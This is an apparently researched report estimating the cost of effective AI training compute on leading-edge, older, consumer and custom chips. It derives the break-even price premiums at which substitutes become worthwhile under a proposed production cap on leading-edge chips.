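# What a usable unit of AI training compute costs on leading-edge, older and consumer chips

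## How to price a unit of useful training compute

Training an AI model consists mostly of a very large number of multiplications and additions, which developers spread over thousands of specialized chips and run for weeks. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that hardware is the biggest expense in AI development and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the leading chips. Because so few factories are involved, a limit on production is conceivable, and some writers on AI governance have proposed one to slow the largest training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that governments agree on a threshold for high-performance AI chips and then give manufacturers production quotas and licenses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international control, two of which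 include a production cap.

If such a cap took effect, the chips it covers would become scarce and more expensive. Buyers would then look at hardware outside the cap. At what price would switching save them money?

If a quota limited new production of leading-edge chips, buyers would have roughly three other sources of compute. The first is older AI chips already in data centers, such as Nvidia's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022), which would remain after the quota began. The second is gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which do the same kind of arithmetic and are sold to consumers. The third is new AI chips made on older production processes, which have coarser features than the leading edge. Huawei already does something similar. After US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, the Chinese company set up a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips, which by Epoch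 AI's count were about 6% of AI chips in 2025. This report calls each of these three sources a substitute class, and a leading-edge chip subject to the quota a capped chip.

Whether all of this hardware would fall outside a cap depends on how the drafters define an AI chip. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) could cover gaming cards, because it leaves room to include hardware that was not designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues instead that governments could probably exempt consumer cards if they made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to stop any one actor from stockpiling them. The price at which switching to exempt hardware becomes worthwhile matters here,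 because an exemption is harmless only while that hardware is poor value.

### From peak rate to useful work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s measures speed, and 1 TFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second. A chip's specification sheet lists its peak rate, which means little without two qualifications.

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, or how many bits each number takes up. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, at some loss of accuracy. The listed peak also depends on whether it assumes sparsity. The chipmaker AMD lists one of its accelerators at 5,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 "with Structured Sparsity" and 2,500 without. The chip does no more arithmetic with sparsity. According to *peak FLOPS*, an online reference page, two of every four values are zero, and the higher figure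 counts the steps that the chip can skip. Large training runs do not normally arrange their numbers this way, so the price per unit of compute should be based on the lower figure.

In practice, chips don't reach even that lower figure, partly because of power limits. Nvidia's A100 can run at 1,410 MHz, but on a standard supercomputing benchmark its power limit holds it to a sustained maximum of about 1,305 MHz, 7% less. H100s usually reach at most 80–85% of their peak rate, according to "All About Rooflines", a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

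Time spent waiting for memory further reduces a chip's useful compute. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and an H100 can do about 300 BF16 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its own memory. A calculation with fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. Multiplying two long lists of numbers element by element and adding up the results needs only about half an operation per byte, so the units would be idle almost all the time. Training mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves many more operations per byte because the chip can reuse each number it fetches. The textbook's rule of thumb is that a chip is limited by its arithmetic rather than its memory once it handles about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. If the data structures needed to train a model do not fit in the chip's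 memory, the developer can keep some of them in the host computer's memory (offloading), but that data then has to travel over a much slower link.

Training also loses time when chips exchange data. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip does part of a calculation and exchanges results with the others over an interconnect: NVLink within a server or rack, PCIe inside ordinary computers, and InfiniBand or a similar network between servers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead of one common method at 10–15% on 64 chips. A developer can also split the model into stages that run in sequence, but the later stages wait at the start of each batch and the earlier ones wait at the end. With four stages, the loss from waiting is another 15–25%. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning servers to a job at random can make it two to three times slower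 because the traffic congests the network. The interconnect can therefore matter as much as the chip in comparing a data-center rack with a room full of gaming cards.

Engineers roll all of this into one ratio, model FLOP utilization (MFU, or simply utilization), which Google Research introduced in 2022:

utilization = (tokens processed per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak rate

The usual estimate of the FLOP per token is six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as that. Long texts add a further term, and in a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The numerator covers only the arithmetic that the model itself requires. MaxText's *Performance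 metrics*, part of the documentation of a training program, defines this as the same whatever the implementation or hardware. So if a chip is short of memory and has to compute some intermediate results twice, the numerator counts them only once.

Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, reports that even well-optimized models reach only 35–45% utilization, though some training runs do better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports training a model on 128 H100s at a measured 558 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 56% of the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. It also reports this speed as 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, an estimate of the most an H100 can achieve on real matrix multiplications. Either denominator gives the same price, as long as the cost formula uses the same peak rate as the utilization calculation.

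Utilization percentages for different number formats aren't directly comparable, because a chip's peak throughput depends on the format. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports 54% utilization in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8 for a GPT-3-size model trained on 128 H100s with December 2024 software. The FP8 run does about 46% more useful work per hour, because the FP8 peak is twice as high.

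Utilization also leaves out the hours when no training happens. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* that a job could hold 95% utilization on every step and still spend only 60% of its time learning from new data. At Meta, where they work, the largest recommendation models spent just 50–60% of their time that way before the team reworked the software. Those jobs are short and restart often. In a run of several weeks, start-up time hardly matters, but failures do. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs has a 91% chance of breaking down within any three hours, counting only GPU faults.

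Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 21.9 days of training on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. The job had to recover 103 times, about once every five hours. The median recovery reached the first new step in under ten minutes, but the chips needed another half hour or more to get back to nearly full speed, so a typical restart took about an hour. Steps that survived into the final model took up 77% of the elapsed time. This percentage, which Reflection AI calls goodput, is the uptime in the cost formula. It reached 92% in the last stretch, after the engineers had fixed a batch of problems.

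Reflection AI reports 21% utilization at steady speed but 18% averaged over all steps, because training takes time to return to full speed after each restart. Uptime doesn't account for these slow periods, so useful compute is the 18% average multiplied by the 77% uptime, or about 14% of peak. Using 21% instead would overstate the useful work by a sixth. The uptime figure also depends on how to treat the 1.7 of the 21.9 days when the company used the cluster for other things. Excluding those days, on the grounds that another project should pay for them, raises uptime to about 83%.

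What remains after utilization and downtime is the effective training FLOP, an operation that advances the run. It is the unit worth pricing.

### What an hour costs

The owner's hourly cost per chip includes the chip and the server it sits in, with its ordinary processors, memory and storage. It also includes the network, a building with cooling and a grid connection, electricity, repairs, staff and the cost of capital, which is the return the money could have earned elsewhere. The calculation spreads the cost of each purchase over its working life.

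Patel and Nishball put the price of an eight-chip H100 server at around $190,000 in August 2025. For a very large cloud company, storage, networking and other items raised the total to $250,000, or $31,250 per chip, excluding the building and electricity.

To turn a purchase price into an hourly charge, an analyst multiplies it by a capital recovery factor and divides by the number of hours in a year. The factor is the fraction of the price that the owner has to earn each year to cover the purchase and the cost of capital. With a yearly cost of capital r and a life of n years, it is r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt data center gives a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. At 0.24, an H100 priced at $31,250 costs $7,500 a year, or 86 cents an hour, excluding power, premises and upkeep. Patel and Nishball, with their own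 assumptions about financing and lifetime, put the total cost of an H100 at $1.42 an hour.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Powering a 1,000-watt chip costs under ten cents an hour, at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI uses and with 14% added for cooling and other overhead. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

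Annual cost depends on how long the computing equipment lasts, which is uncertain. The same data center costs about $8.5 billion a year under Epoch AI's standard assumptions, $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody has run the current generation of chips for seven years, so their lifetime is partly a guess about how soon better chips will make them obsolete. If a cap slowed the arrival of new chips, old ones would stay worth running for longer, and their cost per hour would fall. For a chip bought years ago, the amount to spread over its remaining life is its current resale price, not its original price.

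A rental price is what a customer pays a cloud provider per chip-hour. It differs from the owner's cost because it includes the provider's margin and, when chips are short, a scarcity premium that can grow even if the cost of owning the chip doesn't change. Analysts track the two separately. For example, SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* calculates the hourly cost from servers, networking, premises, power and capital, then compares it with market rents. A company that rents chips should compare rental prices. Comparing the owner's cost of one chip with the rental price of another is a mistake, because the result reflects the provider's margin as much as the hardware.

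Chip-hours on the same model of chip can also differ in value. Patel and Nishball report that an older Google Cloud H100 service delivered 10% less utilization than the average provider on one type of model and 15–20% less on another, and they conclude that its customers should pay 10–20% less. For owners, the cost also depends on how they account for spare chips. Reflection AI trained on 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight in reserve, running less urgent work on them. Charging the whole rack to the training run would raise the cost of each chip used for training by an eighth.

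With both halves in hand, the cost formula is short:

effective FLOP per dollar = peak rate × utilization × uptime × 3,600 ÷ hourly cost

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The inverse of the formula gives dollars per effective FLOP. A convenient unit for this price is 10¹⁸ FLOP (a billion billion), because a dollar buys on the order of that many on current hardware.

### The break-even price

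Suppose a capped chip has a purchase price P. Let a be the fraction of that price that the owner has to recover per hour, so that a·P is the hourly charge for the chip itself. (With Epoch AI's factor, a is 0.24 divided by the 8,760 hours in a year.) Let o be all the other hourly costs, and E the effective FLOP that the chip delivers in an hour. A substitute delivers effective FLOP at a cost of c dollars each. The two cost the same when the capped chip's price has risen to P\*, where

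(a·P\* + o) ÷ E = c

which rearranges to P\* = (c·E − o) ÷ a. The break-even premium is P\*/P − 1, the proportional rise in the capped chip's price at which a buyer no longer cares which of the two to use.

An invented example shows how the pieces interact. Chip L is a leading-edge chip under a cap. It costs $2.00 an hour to own, $1.20 for the chip and $0.80 for everything else. Chip S is a slower substitute that costs $0.40 an hour. In this example, neither chip ever breaks down.

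| | Chip L | Chip S |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 200 TFLOP/s |
| Utilization | 50% | 40% |
| Effective rate | 500 TFLOP/s | 80 TFLOP/s |
| Hourly cost | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Effective FLOP per dollar | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.72 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ effective FLOP | $1.11 | $1.39 |

L and S have the same peak rate per dollar, so a buyer with only the specification sheets and hourly costs would have no reason to prefer either. But S costs 1.25 times as much per effective FLOP. Replacing one L takes 6.25 S chips, which together cost $2.50 an hour.

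So L's hourly cost has to rise from $2.00 to $2.50 before S breaks even. The cap raises the price of the chip but not the cost of the network, building or power, so the chip's hourly charge has to rise by the full 50 cents, from $1.20 to $1.70, or about 42%. At Epoch AI's recovery factor, that corresponds to an increase in the chip's price from $43,800 to $62,050.

The premium is larger than the 25% gap in total cost because the chip is only 60% of the total, and 25% divided by 0.6 is 42%. In general, the premium equals the gap in cost per effective FLOP divided by the chip's share of the hourly cost. The 60% matches the share that Epoch AI gives for servers, but a server contains more than AI chips, so the chips' own share is lower and the premium higher. At a share of 40%, the same 25% gap would mean a premium of over 60% on the chip's price.

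Small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the premium. If S reaches 30% utilization instead of 40%, the premium rises from 42% to 111%, and at 20% it is 250%. With the utilizations in the table, but 90% uptime for L and 80% for S, the premium is 68%. This sensitivity is the main reason to work through real hardware case by case, since a substitute's specification sheet doesn't list its utilization.

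The formula also assumes that the substitute's price stays fixed, but in a real market it would change. If a rush of buyers raised the hourly cost of S by a fifth, to $0.48, the premium would double to 83%. A cap that made leading chips more expensive would tend to raise the price of substitutes too, at least those in fixed supply, such as old A100s. Manufacturers could make more new chips on an older process, but only after someone had built the capacity.

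The premium can also be negative, which would mean that the substitute is already cheaper per effective FLOP and that buyers should have switched without any cap. If they haven't, either the utilization in the formula is too high or something outside the formula is stopping them. The second explanation has some support in the case of gaming cards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says their cost-effectiveness advantage goes unexploited for a mix of legal and practical reasons.

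## What price lists say: Epoch AI's data on AI chips sold since 2023

The break-even formula requires each chip's peak rate and purchase price. Epoch AI has collected both for 24 AI chips sold since 2023. It uses them to calculate how much peak performance buyers got, on average, per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter up to the end of 2025.

Performance here means Total Processing Performance (TPP). Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying a chip's peak rate in each number format by the number of bits in that format and taking the highest product. Nvidia's A100 does about 312 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so both products are about 5 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations a second. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from looking twice as good because its maker quotes its speed in a format half as wide.

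Epoch AI assigns each chip one representative price, roughly what buyers paid when it started shipping in volume. The exception is the H100, which Epoch AI pools with its successor, the H200, and prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The figure for each quarter is the total performance of all the chips sold divided by the total spent on them, which weights each chip by the amount spent on it.

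On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the three years of data contain one big jump, the 49% describes those years but is a shaky forecast. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

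Individual chips hardly got cheaper. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, improved from 1.72 to 1.76 times the H100's 2025 level over its first year, entirely because of inflation, since its price in the data never changes. The H100 gained 25% in almost three years from price cuts and inflation together. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from buyers switching to different chips.

The table gives each chip's latest figure in the series, with the prices Epoch AI considers plausible. The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed to comply with US export rules for China. Trainium2 is Amazon's chip and the TPU v6e is Google's.

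| Chip | Price | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | GB300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 | 7.3 |
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| H100 | $26,000 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1.76 | 1.3 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 4.38 | 0.5 |
| TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | 5.88 | 0.4 |

The last column gives a first, naive break-even ratio, which assumes that the chip is the only cost and that every chip reaches the same utilization and uptime. The price of a GB300 would have to rise to 2.3 times its present level before an H100 at $26,000 was equally good value, and to 3.6 times before an A100 was. In the formula, these are premiums of about 130% and 260%.

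Even taken at face value, these ratios are imprecise. Depending on which ends of the two price ranges are compared, the H100 ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.1 and the A100 ratio from 2.6 to 5.0. The A100 price also dates from 2022 and 2023, when Nvidia still sold the chip new, whereas a buyer under a cap would pay the second-hand price. The ratios would also change over time. If capped chips kept improving at 49% a year while H100s stayed the same, a ratio of 2.3 would become 3.5 a year later.

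H20 sales are the closest example in the data of a market under a cap. Chinese buyers could not legally get the H100, and they spent about $18 billion on H20s from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. In 2024 these large buyers paid nearly three times as much per unit of peak performance as H100 buyers did elsewhere. They may have accepted this partly because they wanted H20s for running models, where memory and communication count for more than they do in TPP. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an index from November 2026 that adds those two factors. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

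### What the prices cover

These prices cover only the accelerator. A slower chip needs more servers for the same work, so leaving out the server makes old hardware look cheaper to use than it is. Epoch AI gives enough detail for a rough correction. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server launched at $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip, and public listings for H100 servers are around $35,000 per chip. At those prices, the A100 delivers 0.44 times the H100's performance per dollar instead of 0.65. The prices are from different dates and large buyers get discounts, but including the server probably does lower the A100's relative performance per dollar. Epoch AI also has a price-performance measure that divides the price of an eight-chip server by eight, which is closer to the hardware cost of training.

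Electricity costs also count against older chips. Among Nvidia's data-center chips, performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), so an old chip is further behind new ones on electricity costs than on purchase price.

The Google and Amazon chip prices aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's because they are estimates of what the two companies pay for their own chips. Nvidia's prices include its profit, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin on AI chips at roughly 75%. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that arranges their manufacture at TSMC. Broadcom spends $1,600–1,900 to make a v6e and charges Google about $4,100. Each Trainium2 costs Amazon an estimated $4,000. Until recently, outside customers couldn't buy either chip, and renting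 one means paying the cloud company's margin too.

At listed prices, the v6e delivers 3.3 times the GB200's performance per dollar. A standalone B200, the same Blackwell chip outside a rack, costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make. When both chips are priced at manufacturing cost, the v6e's lead over the B200 shrinks to about 1.5 times. The TPU seems to be cheap hardware for its performance, but more than half of the listed gap comes from differences in whose profit the prices include.

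A quota on leading-edge AI chips would presumably include TPUs and Trainium chips, since TSMC makes them too, so they would not be a way around a cap. At list prices, the v6e would have to become nine times as expensive before Google preferred A100s. This overstates Google's reluctance to switch, because if a cap made compute scarce, Google could rent out or sell each TPU for much more than it paid, and losing that income is part of the cost of keeping the chip for its own use.

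### Speed that a training run may not use

Multiplying speed by bit width is fair as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. This holds for most chips, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out an exception, the B300 (the chip in GB300 systems). Its peak is 4,500 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 14,000 in FP4, more than three times as high. TPP uses the highest product of speed and bit width, so FP4 raises the B300's score by 56%.

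Developers who train in FP8 or BF16 don't benefit from the FP4 bonus. Without it, the GB300's 2.33 falls to 1.5, below the GB200's 1.76, so the newer chip is worse value on paper for 8-bit training. Its buyers are paying mainly for about 100 GB of extra memory, which may well raise utilization.

For the A100 the distortion runs the other way. TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but a training run needs the same number of operations in either format. The A100 has no FP8 mode, so a developer who can train in FP8 on a newer chip gets twice the operations there for the same TPP. The naive ratio therefore depends heavily on the format:

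| Formats used for training | GB300 against H100 | GB300 against A100 |
|---|---|---|
| As listed (TPP) | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| BF16 on both | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| FP8 where available, BF16 on the A100 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| FP4 on the GB300, FP8 on the H100, BF16 on the A100 | 4.7 | 14 |

The FP8 row is probably the best guide to current practice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the series, measures total computing power in 8-bit operations on the grounds that major labs now widely train with them. In real runs, FP8 less than doubles the useful work a chip does. Patel and Nishball measured a gain of 46% on the H100. With the same gain on a GB300, the A100 ratio would be about 3.4. The FP4 row assumes that FP4 operations are as good for learning as wider ones and that the chip sustains the same share of its peak, which is generous to the GB300.

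### Why other series grow more slowly, and where gaming cards stand

Other measures of chip price-performance show slower progress. Epoch AI found in 2022 that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all graphics chips and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or 32% and 40% a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) draws on Epoch AI's wider hardware dataset, which now covers more than 180 accelerators. In *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, Ponce (2026) plots the 51 chips in the Our World in Data series and finds that the best performance per dollar available rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2022, or 37% a year.

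The number format explains much of the difference. Our World in Data's series uses 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), and Epoch AI lists the A100's ordinary FP32 speed as 19 TFLOP/s, a sixteenth of its BF16 speed. The BF16 figure comes from tensor cores, circuits Nvidia introduced in 2017 to multiply tables of numbers. Our World in Data's series leaves out these circuits, which do most of the computation in training.

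Even within 16-bit arithmetic, the result depends on how an analyst treats tensor cores. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that raw 16-bit speed grew 36% a year and treated tensor cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues count tensor cores as part of the same trend, look only at Nvidia's data-center chips, and find that speed doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 62% a year. They also find that launch prices doubled about every five years. Together, those two trends imply that 16-bit performance per dollar grew roughly 41% a year, which is within the interval around Epoch AI's 49%. The rest of the gap could easily come from the short period, the weighting by spending, the FP4 bonus and the cheap TPUs.

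Break-even prices depend more on the level of performance per dollar than on its growth rate, and the FP32 series is misleading about levels. It includes several gaming cards that the sales-based series leaves out, including Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX 4090. Its best performer is also a gaming card, AMD's RX 7900 XTX, at more than 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar. An A100 at the dataset's release price of $15,000 provides about 1.3 billion. This roughly 40-fold gap overstates the gaming card's value for training because the comparison excludes the A100's tensor cores.

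A fairer comparison uses 16-bit tensor speed. CodeSOTA's *RTX 4090* (2026) lists that card at 165 TFLOP/s and a launch price of $1,599, which is 2.7 times as much speed per dollar as the H100 and 1.8 times as much as the GB300. The naive break-even premium is therefore negative, yet data centers have not filled up with gaming cards, so the list-price comparison must be leaving out something large. Memory may be one such factor, since the same specification sheet gives the card 24 GB, compared with the H100's 80 GB.

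### From list price to training cost

Amazon's first Trainium chip is a useful test of how much of a list-price advantage remains in use. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *HLAT*, trained language models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on up to 4,096 of these chips. A server with 16 of them had a peak rate of 3,040 TFLOP/s in BF16 and rented for $21.50 an hour. Amazon's server with eight A100s had a peak of 2,496 TFLOP/s and rented for $32.77 an hour. At these prices and peak rates, an operation on Trainium cost 54% as much as one on an A100.

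Trainium's training cost per token was about 60% of the A100's. Its advantage shrank from a factor of 1.86 to 1.67, so Trainium reached about nine-tenths of the A100's utilization. That is a small loss for a new chip with immature software. The result calls for caution, however, because the whole team worked for Amazon, which also set both rental prices. The baseline was also a 7-billion-parameter model on four A100 servers, which tested the A100's networking only lightly.

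The 60% also excludes downtime. In an early experimental run without automatic recovery from faults, the Trainium cluster was up only 78% of the time. Automatic recovery raised that to 99% in the main training. If the Trainium cluster had stayed at 78% while A100 users had 99%, the relative cost would have been 76%. Hourly prices also exclude engineering work. The team had to adapt its training scripts to the chip, and a rounding method that worked for the small model made the large one learn less well.

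Google's newer TPU v7 seems to lose more of its on-paper advantage in practice, though the evidence comes from running models, not training them. Epoch AI rates the v7 at 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed. At the estimated $12,000 Google pays for each chip, the v7 has about five times the H100's performance per dollar and 2.8 times the GB200's. SemiAnalysis measured up to 50% better performance per dollar for the v7 than for Nvidia's B200 and B300. Some of the advantage shrinks because SemiAnalysis uses the total cost of ownership, which includes the servers, power and buildings that any of these chips would need.

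The chips are usable for training at the largest scale. In November 2025, *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3 relied on TPUs and Trainium for most of their training and inference. By then Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest, mainly for training. For a developer who can get TPUs, they are the capped chips to compare against. If the 50% held for training too, the break-even ratio for an H100 would be up to 1.5 times as high against a TPU as against Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

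## Blackwell racks against the older H100

Nvidia's H100 and its successor, Blackwell, are the easiest pair of chips to compare on more than list price, because SemiAnalysis estimates what each costs to own and Nvidia publishes training speeds for both on the same models. The most important Blackwell system for training is the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips connected by NVLink.

In August 2025 Patel and Nishball put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.1 million for a very large cloud company, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. The higher figure is about $54,000 per chip, compared with $31,250 for an H100 on the same basis. Running costs differ less than purchase prices, although a GB200 draws 1,200 watts and an H100 draws 700. With all costs included, a GB200 costs its owner about 1.6 times as much per hour as an H100.

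To match the H100's cost per effective FLOP, a GB200 therefore has to do at least 1.6 times as much useful work per hour. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists the GB200's BF16 peak as 2,500 TFLOP/s, about 2.5 times the H100's 989. The GB200 would cost more per effective FLOP only if its combined utilization and uptime were more than a third lower than the H100's.

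### What an H100 sustains

Patel and Nishball's H100 results come from Nvidia's own cluster, where every eight-chip server has eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand links. One test trains a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 128 chips, divided into four groups of 32 that each hold a full copy of the model. Within a group, four chips share the work of each layer, and the layers run in stages. NVLink would allow eight chips to share a layer, but that would cut the matrices into strips too narrow to multiply efficiently.

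During 2024, BF16 utilization on this test rose from 34% to 54% and FP8 utilization from 29.5% to 39.5% on the same hardware, because Nvidia's engineers wrote faster routines for multiplying and for moving data between chips. At $1.42 per chip-hour, the cost of FP8 training fell from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens. Companies had been deploying H100s in large numbers for a year by January 2024, so early owners paid the higher price for some time.

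A larger test trained Meta's Llama 3 405B on clusters of 576 to 2,304 chips. Utilization stayed near 54% in BF16 and 43% in FP8 at every cluster size. BF16 training cost $1.95 per million tokens, or about $29 million for a full run of 15 trillion tokens. Each token takes about 2.52 trillion FLOP (six times the 405 billion parameters, plus 4% for attention), so 10¹⁸ effective FLOP cost 77 cents in BF16. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP8. At 43% utilization, the same amount of compute costs 46 cents.

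The benchmark was run under good conditions. Meta's own run, on 16,000 H100s, reached 41% utilization in BF16, and 38% in a later phase with much longer texts. At 41% and the same hourly cost, the price is 97 cents before any downtime, about 30% more than at the benchmark's utilization.

### Blackwell's first year

When Patel and Nishball published these results, nobody had completed a frontier-scale training run on GB200 racks. They blamed immature software and unreliable hardware. The software problem was worse than usual because Blackwell can't run the H100's kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. Engineers had to rewrite them from scratch, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026).

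The hardware problem in the Blackwell racks was the copper backplane that carries NVLink traffic within each rack. It kept producing errors even after long burn-in tests, and operators lacked good tools for tracing them. These faults are expensive because the chips in a training run have to stay synchronized. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced accelerators, reports that one failed server can interrupt the entire job.

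In the September 2025 results in Nvidia's *Performance Summary Archive*, a GB200 trained Llama 3.1 405B at 1,840 TFLOP/s and an H100 at 763, a ratio of 2.4. The batch sizes and chip counts differed, but the ratio is well above the 1.6 at which a GB200 with equal uptime would match the H100 on cost. Even with only two-thirds of the H100's uptime, the GB200 would have matched it. Developers probably held back more because they did not want to risk a run of several months on racks they couldn't debug than because of the average cost.

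By late 2026 that reluctance had gone. Reflection AI trained its Beam model on more than 6,000 GB300s. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the company pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, in its 4-bit format NVFP4. In June, Microsoft Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports runs on 10,240 chips in November, one with GB200s and one with GB300s. These short runs are good evidence that racks can work together at scale, but not that they will keep running for weeks.

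Software updates sped up training much more for some kinds of model than for others. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Its training speed on GB300s rose by only 5% between the November 2025 and June 2026 releases. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Nvidia reports that DeepSeek-V3's training speed on the same GB300 racks rose 1.5-fold in six months, to 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip. It attributes much of the later gain to letting the chips run a whole training step without waiting for the host processor, and to overlapping communication with arithmetic. The August 2026 release brought no further gain.

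These speeds also require Nvidia's own training library, Megatron Core. Google's JAX reached 1,025 TFLOP/s on the same model and hardware, after Nvidia's engineers had made it nearly ten times faster in six months. For teams that adopt the new chip early or use different tools, slower software can cancel out the chip's speed advantage and even leave them worse off.

### The cost of an effective FLOP in 2026

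SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 — B200 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* lists hourly ownership costs from July 2026 for a very large cloud company. An H100 costs $1.17 an hour and a GB200 costs $1.86, which is still 1.6 times as much. The table combines these costs with the training speeds in Nvidia's *Performance Summary* and earlier releases. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers, and the GB200 and GB300 are their counterparts in 72-chip racks. All speeds are for FP8 training, in TFLOP/s per chip, and the costs don't account for downtime.

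| Chip | Hourly cost | Llama 3.1 405B: speed | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP | DeepSeek-V3: speed | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | 822 | $0.40 | 338 | $0.96 |
| B200 | $1.73 | – | – | 732 | $0.66 |
| B300 | $2.26 | – | – | 920 | $0.68 |
| GB200 | $1.86 | 2,129 | $0.24 | 1,292 | $0.40 |
| GB300 | $2.31 | 2,646 | $0.24 | 1,648 | $0.39 |

An effective FLOP costs 1.6 times as much on an H100 as on either rack for the dense model, and about 2.4 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. The second ratio is less certain, because the H100's DeepSeek-V3 speed dates from September 2025 and the racks' speeds from June 2026. Nvidia tested another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3 235B, with the same April 2026 software on both chips, and an effective FLOP cost 2.1 times as much on the H100 as on a GB200. The racks were another 30% faster by June.

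The dense result is close to the estimate from list prices. Epoch AI's figures give the GB200 1.76 times the H100's peak performance per dollar, and the measured advantage is 1.63 times. Training costs the same here on the GB300 as on the GB200, although the GB300 looked like worse value for 8-bit training. Higher utilization seems to have made up for the extra price of the GB300's larger memory. Nvidia credits that memory, which reduces the need to split the model across chips or recompute results, and the chip's higher power limit.

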